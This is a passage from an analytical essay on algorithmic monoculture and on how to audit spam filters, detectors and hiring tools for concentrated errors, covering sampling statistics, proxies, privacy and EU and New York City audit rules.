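That changes when many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data. If the algorithm has learned from a few unlucky examples that graduates of one college make bad employees, a graduate of that college may be rejected by every employer in the industry. Losing so many opportunities limits a person's freedom and standing in ways that are wrong under several moral theories, so Creel and Hellman think it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that serves the employers' aims may not justify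 so much harm. An algorithm can pass the usual tests for fairness between groups and still exclude the same individuals everywhere.

They say the complaint is stronger when the exclusion is more complete and the lost opportunity matters more. By that standard, a choir whose newsletter goes to spam has a weak complaint. A makeup artist who loses her Instagram account has a stronger one if most of her clients find her there, even though only one company made the mistake. A system can have high stakes even if each decision is minor, because a single sender or advertiser may depend on many of those decisions.

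Creel and Hellman propose breaking up the pattern of exclusion by choosing randomly among models, which doesn't require finding every arbitrary rule. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model misses only Alice while another misses only Juan. An employer that picks one of the two at random for each decision gives both Alice and Juan a chance, with little or no loss of accuracy.

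Email providers could also choose among spam filters at random. If two of three equally good filters block a newsletter, choosing a filter at random for each issue would deliver about a third of the issues, whereas always using one of those two would deliver none. Over many messages, more senders would lose at least one, but fewer would lose all of them. The drawback is that a spammer whose message gets past only one of the three filters could resend it until that filter handled it. Employers don't face this problem to the same degree.

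### The case for consistent decisions

Raghavan, whose 2021 paper helped start this debate, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the complaint about exclusion fails in hiring because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, although different algorithms would change which ten.

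They also say that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes would follow directly from one ranking instead of depending on how several rankings interact and which firm hires first. They do not accept that fairness requires every candidate to have some chance of every job, since some candidates are better qualified.

A shared algorithm could also combine many judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many separate estimates. Firms that each used their own estimate came close behind, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting many estimates may be too expensive in practice.

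Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs is convincing, but it depends on scarcity, which most of the low-stakes systems in question lack. Delivering the choir's newsletter doesn't push another sender's message out of the inbox, and clearing one student of cheating doesn't convict another. Filters usually compare each item with a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. They dismiss that case for hiring because it would require extra jobs. But they agree that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film awards, where there is no scarcity because every jury could honour the same actor.

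They add that competition would limit the damage, since audiences would lose interest in awards shows that all picked the same winner. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) offers mixed evidence on whether markets correct this kind of agreement. It modelled a freight market in which language models made choices for shippers. The models made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, such as how prices, capacity and ratings responded. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while people in the same games learned to differ.

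Freight prices can change when everybody makes the same choice, but wrongly filtering a newsletter produces no similar signal. Readers rarely know what they have missed, so an email provider gains few customers by delivering mail that its competitors block.

The argument that consistent decisions are easier to correct applies better to filters. Removing a mistaken entry from a blocklist can help every mail system that uses the list, whereas a sender facing ten separate filters may need ten successful appeals. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and disagreement between systems is one of the best ways to find it. Outlook and Yahoo treated the two parties' campaign email so differently from Gmail that outsiders had reason to question all three filters. If all three had used the same filter, comparing them would have shown no difference.

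## How to audit low-stakes systems for aggregate harm

An operator that reviews mistakes one at a time may never notice that its spam filter has blocked every newsletter from one choir since March. An aggregate audit adds up a system's errors over time, across groups and for each person. The statistics are mostly routine, but auditors have to decide which errors matter most, and few laws require anyone to audit a spam filter this way.

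### What to count

An auditor can count total errors, the gap in error rates between groups, or the share of people the system repeatedly gets wrong. Each measure can favour a different system. Suppose an email provider has 1,000 legitimate senders, of whom 900 write in a common language and 100 in a rare one. Each sends 100 messages a year, and the provider is choosing among three filters that catch the same amount of spam.

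| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrongly blocks | 1 message from every sender | 9 messages from every rare-language sender | 80 messages from each of 10 senders, 1 of whom uses the rare language |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate, common language | 1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| False positive rate, rare language | 1% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Senders who lose most of their mail | 0 | 0 | 10 |

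Filter C makes the fewest errors and treats the two language groups equally, but it nearly silences ten people. Filter B silences nobody, but all its errors fall on one group. Filter A makes the most errors, yet many people would choose it because nobody loses more than one message.

### Whether trivial harms add up

Choosing Filter A over Filter C means accepting 200 more errors to spare ten people a serious loss. Philosophers disagree about whether many trivial harms can outweigh a serious one.

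Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that many minor harms can together outweigh a serious one, and that enough mild headaches would be worse than one death. He pointed out that most people oppose a much lower speed limit even though it would save lives. They seem to accept that convenience for millions of drivers can outweigh some deaths.

T. M. Scanlon took the opposite view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

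On Norcross's view, sparing 100 million people a moment's annoyance from spam could justify ruining one charity's appeal. On Scanlon's view, annoyance alone couldn't justify it, but preventing serious fraud might. A defender of Scanlon can also answer the point about speed limits by saying that each driver accepts a small risk in return for their own convenience, and nobody knows in advance who will die. That defence is weaker for Filter C if the ten senders share a feature that makes their exclusion predictable.

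Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers" example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is closer to the problem of repeated errors. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly.

In Parfit's case the tiny harms all fall on the same people, as they do when one sender loses 80 newsletters. Adding up one person's losses doesn't require weighing that person against anyone else, so Scanlon and Norcross can both readily accept it. Counting the people repeatedly affected by a system's errors therefore avoids part of the dispute. The auditor still has to decide how much loss is serious, and whether ten silenced senders matter more than a million people who lose one message each.

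Like the many torturers in Parfit's example, ten email providers could each block a little of a charity's mail, and an audit of any one of them would find only a minor problem.

An auditor can report all three counts without settling the philosophy. The operator or regulator then has to defend its choice among them openly.

### Sampling and judging items

The auditor first has to define a mistake, for example by settling whether spam means unsolicited or unwanted email.

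The next step is to draw random samples of both blocked and passed items. The blocked sample shows how many legitimate items the system stopped. The passed sample shows how much it missed, and also how many legitimate items there were in total, which the auditor needs for the false positive rate. If the system blocked *B* items and passed *P*, and reviewers find that a share *q* of the blocked sample and a share *r* of the passed sample are legitimate, then:

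False positive rate = *Bq* / (*Bq* + *Pr*)

Suppose a filter blocked 40,000 messages from one group and passed 160,000. Reviewers sample both sets and judge 5% of the blocked messages and 98% of the passed messages to be legitimate. The filter therefore stopped about 2,000 of 158,800 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 1.3%. An auditor who pooled samples of 1,000 blocked and 1,000 passed messages would find 50 wrongful blocks among 1,030 legitimate messages and report a rate of 4.9%, almost four times too high.

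Some mail is in neither pile because the provider refuses it before receiving the content. The audit should include the logs of those refusals, although reviewers can judge only the sender in those cases.

Reviewers should see the items in mixed order, without knowing what the system decided, because they may otherwise defer to it. At least two people who know the language or dialect should judge each item separately. The auditor should report how often they disagree and calculate the error rate twice, counting the disputed items first as mistakes and then as correct decisions. Appeals can't replace this review, because some groups appeal much less readily than others.

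### How many items are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to be able to tell a false positive rate of 1% in one group from a rate of 2% in another. Two conventions determine the sample size. The 5% significance level means that if the groups' rates are really equal, the test will wrongly report a gap one time in 20. Power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the test will detect it four times in five. The usual formula for the number of legitimate items needed from each group is:

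*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, the answer is about 2,300. It grows quickly as errors become rarer or the gap narrows.

| Rates to tell apart | Legitimate items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | About 280 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 |
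| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

These numbers count only legitimate items, so if half of a group's mail is spam, reviewers have to judge about 4,600 messages to find 2,300 legitimate ones. Sampling the blocked messages separately can save much of this work. In the example above, about 4% of the blocked messages would be legitimate at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 8% at a rate of 2%. To tell 4% from 8%, reviewers need only about 550 blocked messages per group, plus a few hundred passed ones to estimate the total amount of legitimate mail.

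The formula also assumes that items are independent, but messages from the same sender rarely are. If an auditor takes *m* messages from each sender, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar the filter's decisions about one sender's messages are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten messages per sender and a *ρ* of 0.5, the auditor needs about 12,700 legitimate messages instead of 2,300, so taking one message from each of 2,300 senders is much less work.

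### Small languages and small senders

If one legitimate post in 1,000 is in Maltese, a random sample would need about 2.3 million legitimate posts to include 2,300 in Maltese. An auditor should therefore sample each language separately and take as many posts from small languages as from large ones.

Some languages won't have enough posts for a reliable estimate. The auditor can collect posts over a year instead of a month, or combine several small languages, though an average for Maltese, Irish and Estonian may hide a serious problem in one of them. If there are few enough posts, reviewers can judge them all. That removes the sampling error for that period, although a handful of posts may still be a poor guide to the next period.

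A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that a system works. If reviewers check 100 legitimate posts and the system blocked none of them, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3% (when a sample of *n* posts contains no errors, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*). The auditor should publish that limit instead of "no errors found".

Leaving small groups out of an audit is worse. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that published audits often gave no result for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. A similar rule for social media would exclude many small languages, even if they had many posts.

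Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares each of 24 languages with a fixed benchmark at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the auditor has a 71% chance of finding at least one gap that isn't real. Testing a second sample from the languages that look worst would catch most of these false alarms.

An error rate is rarely informative for a single small sender. A choir that sends 12 newsletters a year will never generate enough data to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one. But if a provider sends all 12 to spam, chance is an implausible explanation and somebody should look into it. To find out whether a filter treats small senders worse in general, an auditor can sample one message from each of 2,300 small senders and compare the results with those for large senders.

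### Following senders over time

To find repeated errors, the auditor needs to randomly sample senders rather than messages. If one retailer sends a million messages and 1,000 choirs send 300 each, about 77% of randomly sampled messages will come from the retailer, but nearly all randomly sampled senders will be choirs.

Reviewers can check each chosen sender once, by looking at how it collects addresses and at a few of its messages. The auditor then follows the system's decisions about the legitimate senders for several months. Two results are especially useful:

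- The share of legitimate senders who lose at least half of their messages in any month.
- The chance that the system blocks a sender's next message after wrongly blocking one. If a filter blocks 1% of legitimate messages overall but 60% of those that follow a wrongful block, its errors are highly concentrated.

The auditor has to keep senders in the sample after they stop sending. Otherwise Fenollosa, the programmer who gave up running his own mail server, would disappear from the data just when the filters had made him quit.

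How much a wrongful block matters depends on whether other systems make the same error. An auditor can send the same legitimate newsletter to consenting users of several email providers, then calculate the homogenisation ratio and the share of one filter's errors that the others repeat. For an AI-writing detector, the auditor can run the same human-written essays through the other detectors that teachers use. The auditor should also ask which blocklists, vendors and models the systems share.

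### Missing group data and proxies

Operators often don't know which group a person belongs to. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York hiring audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without.

An auditor can calculate how much difference the missing people could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

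*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. If a tool selected 100 of 200 known members of a group, and the group of another 100 applicants is unknown, the selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could have pushed 70% of the reported comparisons below the level that US regulators usually treat as a warning sign. When they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

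When group data are missing altogether, auditors can use proxies, which are characteristics that stand in for group membership. For filters, the most useful are often already in the logs:

- **Language** is easy for software to detect in long texts but harder in short, mixed or dialect posts. Those may be the posts that the filter also gets wrong, so people should check a sample of the language labels.
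- **Domain age** identifies newcomers, including new charities and new spammers. A higher blocking rate for new domains is to be expected, so the auditor should compare only the legitimate ones.
- **Sending volume** measures directly whether a sender is small, but a large charity that uses several domains may look like several small ones. Matching domains to a register of charities would help.

A poor proxy usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a filter's actual false positive rates are 5% for small organisations and 1% for everyone else, but a fifth of the senders labelled "small" are not small, and a twentieth of the other senders are small organisations. If all senders send equal amounts of legitimate mail and the labelling errors are unrelated to the filter's errors, the auditor will measure 4.2% and 1.2%. A proxy can also exaggerate a gap if it selects the people whom the system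 treats worst. That may be why Sap and colleagues found a larger gap by inferred dialect than by self-reported race.

### Privacy

Reviewers may have to read private messages to judge them. An email provider can reduce the intrusion by using volunteers' mail or limiting the sample to newsletters sent to many people, although neither sample would represent all email. It can also replace senders' names with consistent codes, which still let an auditor follow each sender over time.

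Group membership is often more sensitive than the messages. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about race, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows operators of any AI system to process such data to find and correct certain biases. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

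To use this permission, the operator must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must also limit access, delete the data afterwards and not share the data with other parties, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A platform that removes a minority's political posts could probably meet that test, but a provider that misfiles newsletters might struggle. Language, domain age and sending volume aren't special categories in themselves, so an audit based on them may not need this permission, although the ordinary privacy rules still apply.

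An operator could also misuse the data by feeding them back into its filter. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using protected characteristics only for the audit and sending suspicious decisions to a person instead of reversing them automatically. The same separation would suit a moderation system, since a classifier given users' ethnicity could flag them because of it.

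### Who should do the audit

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff can see all decisions and follow senders over time | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
| Dummy accounts | Testers know which items are legitimate and don't need permission to see logs | Artificial accounts lack real users' histories and contacts |
| Data access for researchers | Outsiders can study real decisions and check the company's methods | The company controls the data, and access can be slow |

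Only the operator can do every step of the audit, because outsiders can't see mail that a provider refused or posts that a platform deleted. But an operator that finds an embarrassing gap has little reason to publish it.

Dummy accounts are useful for checking a specific suspicion, particularly in paired tests that change only one feature of a message. They are a poor way to estimate how often real people lose mail, because the testers choose the messages. Using them may also break a platform's terms of service, and a platform that recognises the accounts could treat them differently.

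The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks in the EU. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and the platform can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The data could let outsiders compare false positive rates by language if platforms keep the deleted posts and researchers can find reviewers to judge them.

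These methods work best together. Outsiders can use dummy accounts to find a suspicious pattern, and researchers or auditors with access to the logs can then measure how many people it affects.

### What European law requires

The European Commission still treats spam filters as minimal-risk AI with no specific duties under the AI Act. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists them among the uses that face "no or minimal rules".

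The 2026 amendments didn't add an audit duty. The permission to process sensitive data explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers and professional users of all AI systems, including minimal-risk ones, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people the systems are used on. But they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, and training staff doesn't measure errors.

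The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition doesn't include how many people a system affects or whether it harms the same person repeatedly. The Act does require the Commission to consider effects on many people or on a particular group when it adds uses to the high-risk list. Until the Commission adds spam filters to that list, they stay in the same risk class however many people use them.

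Some other systems in the earlier cases may face stricter rules. The high-risk list includes AI that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests, which could cover some uses of AI-writing detectors. The stricter rules don't apply until December 2027.

The Digital Services Act comes much closer to an aggregate audit. The largest platforms and search engines must assess each year whether their services pose "systemic risks", including risks to free expression and protection from discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems contribute to these risks, and take account of regional and linguistic differences. Each year, an independent auditor must also check whether the company has met its duties, and the company must publish the auditor's report.

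The Act's requirements for measurement are weak. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, who don't have to compare false positive rates between groups or follow users over time. A platform can therefore describe the risk to speakers of a small language without estimating how many of their posts it wrongly removes.

These duties also don't cover ordinary email services, because the Digital Services Act applies them only to search engines and to platforms that spread users' content to the public. So neither Act requires anyone to audit Gmail's spam filter for uneven errors, although Google has to assess the risks of moderation on YouTube.

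### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion to have those tools independently audited every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful effect, but the city's law sets no minimum.

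The ratio measures disparity and not error, because it ignores whether the rejected candidates were qualified.

The law's measure for tools that give scores is weaker still. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. For the same reason, an audit of a filter should test the threshold the operator actually uses.

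Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer also has a reason not to publish bad results, since a rejected candidate could use them in a lawsuit.

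Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software. More than half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Many of the audits showed little about how an employer used its tool. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an audit may contain few or none of the employer's own decisions. It also allows test data when real data are scarce. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

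*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems partly to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes checking the company's governance and risk assessment as well as doing the calculations. For a filter, a governance check could establish who has to act when the audit finds a gap.

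Enforcement has been poor. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the agency. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

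That may be changing. The agency promised to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

A law for low-stakes systems could avoid several of these failures by having the regulator define who is covered, choose the sample and keep all reports in one public archive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such an archive, along with a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. Some companies had replaced their 2023 results with new ones at the same web address.

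### Cost and proportion

If two people each judge 2,300 items from each of two groups, at a minute per item, the judging alone takes about 153 hours of work. A large email provider could easily staff that, but a small web host couldn't, and a choir that uses the host's filter has neither the data nor the expertise for an audit.

The duty to audit should fall mainly on the companies that build or run widely used systems. Volume is a reasonable trigger because the same error rate produces far more mistakes at a large provider than at a small host. The Digital Services Act already sets duties by size, with a threshold of 45 million users.

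Counting only direct users would miss some influential systems. A blocklist may have a small staff and few customers but affect mail to millions of people, so auditors should also count decisions that other companies make with a vendor's data or model. Market share matters too. A platform with 300,000 users would be tiny in Germany but could reach more than half the population of Malta, where people it wrongly excludes may have few alternatives.

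An operator above the threshold could also start with a smaller audit of about 280 legitimate items per group, which is enough to detect the difference between error rates of 1% and 5%. The operator would move to a full audit if that check or a pattern of complaints suggested a problem. Operators of systems that can suspend accounts or trigger misconduct cases should start with the full audit, because a single mistake there does more harm.

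### Spammers and missed abuse

Publishing audits could help spammers learn how a filter works, but a company can publish error rates by language and sender size without revealing its thresholds, signals or decisions on individual messages. Auditors can see those details under a duty of confidentiality. Spammers might learn from a breakdown by domain age that older domains get through more easily, but Google already publicly advises senders to build up volume slowly, which implies that a sending history helps.

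The more serious worry is that operators will reduce their published false positives by letting through more abuse. An operator could cut its false positive rate to zero by switching the filter off. Every audit should therefore report each group's recall alongside its false positive rate, so readers can see whether an operator has fixed its mistakes or just stopped enforcing its rules. Recall is harder to measure when violations are rare. If 1% of passed posts are abusive, reviewers have to read about 10,000 passed posts to find 100 abusive ones.

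Setting a more lenient threshold for the worst-affected group can also backfire. If a provider relaxed its filter for all new domains, spammers would register more of them. The provider would do better to find out why legitimate new senders look suspicious and add evidence that is hard to fake, such as a charity's registration or a record of readers confirming that they signed up. It can then repeat the audit on fresh samples to check whether the gap has narrowed without more spam getting through.
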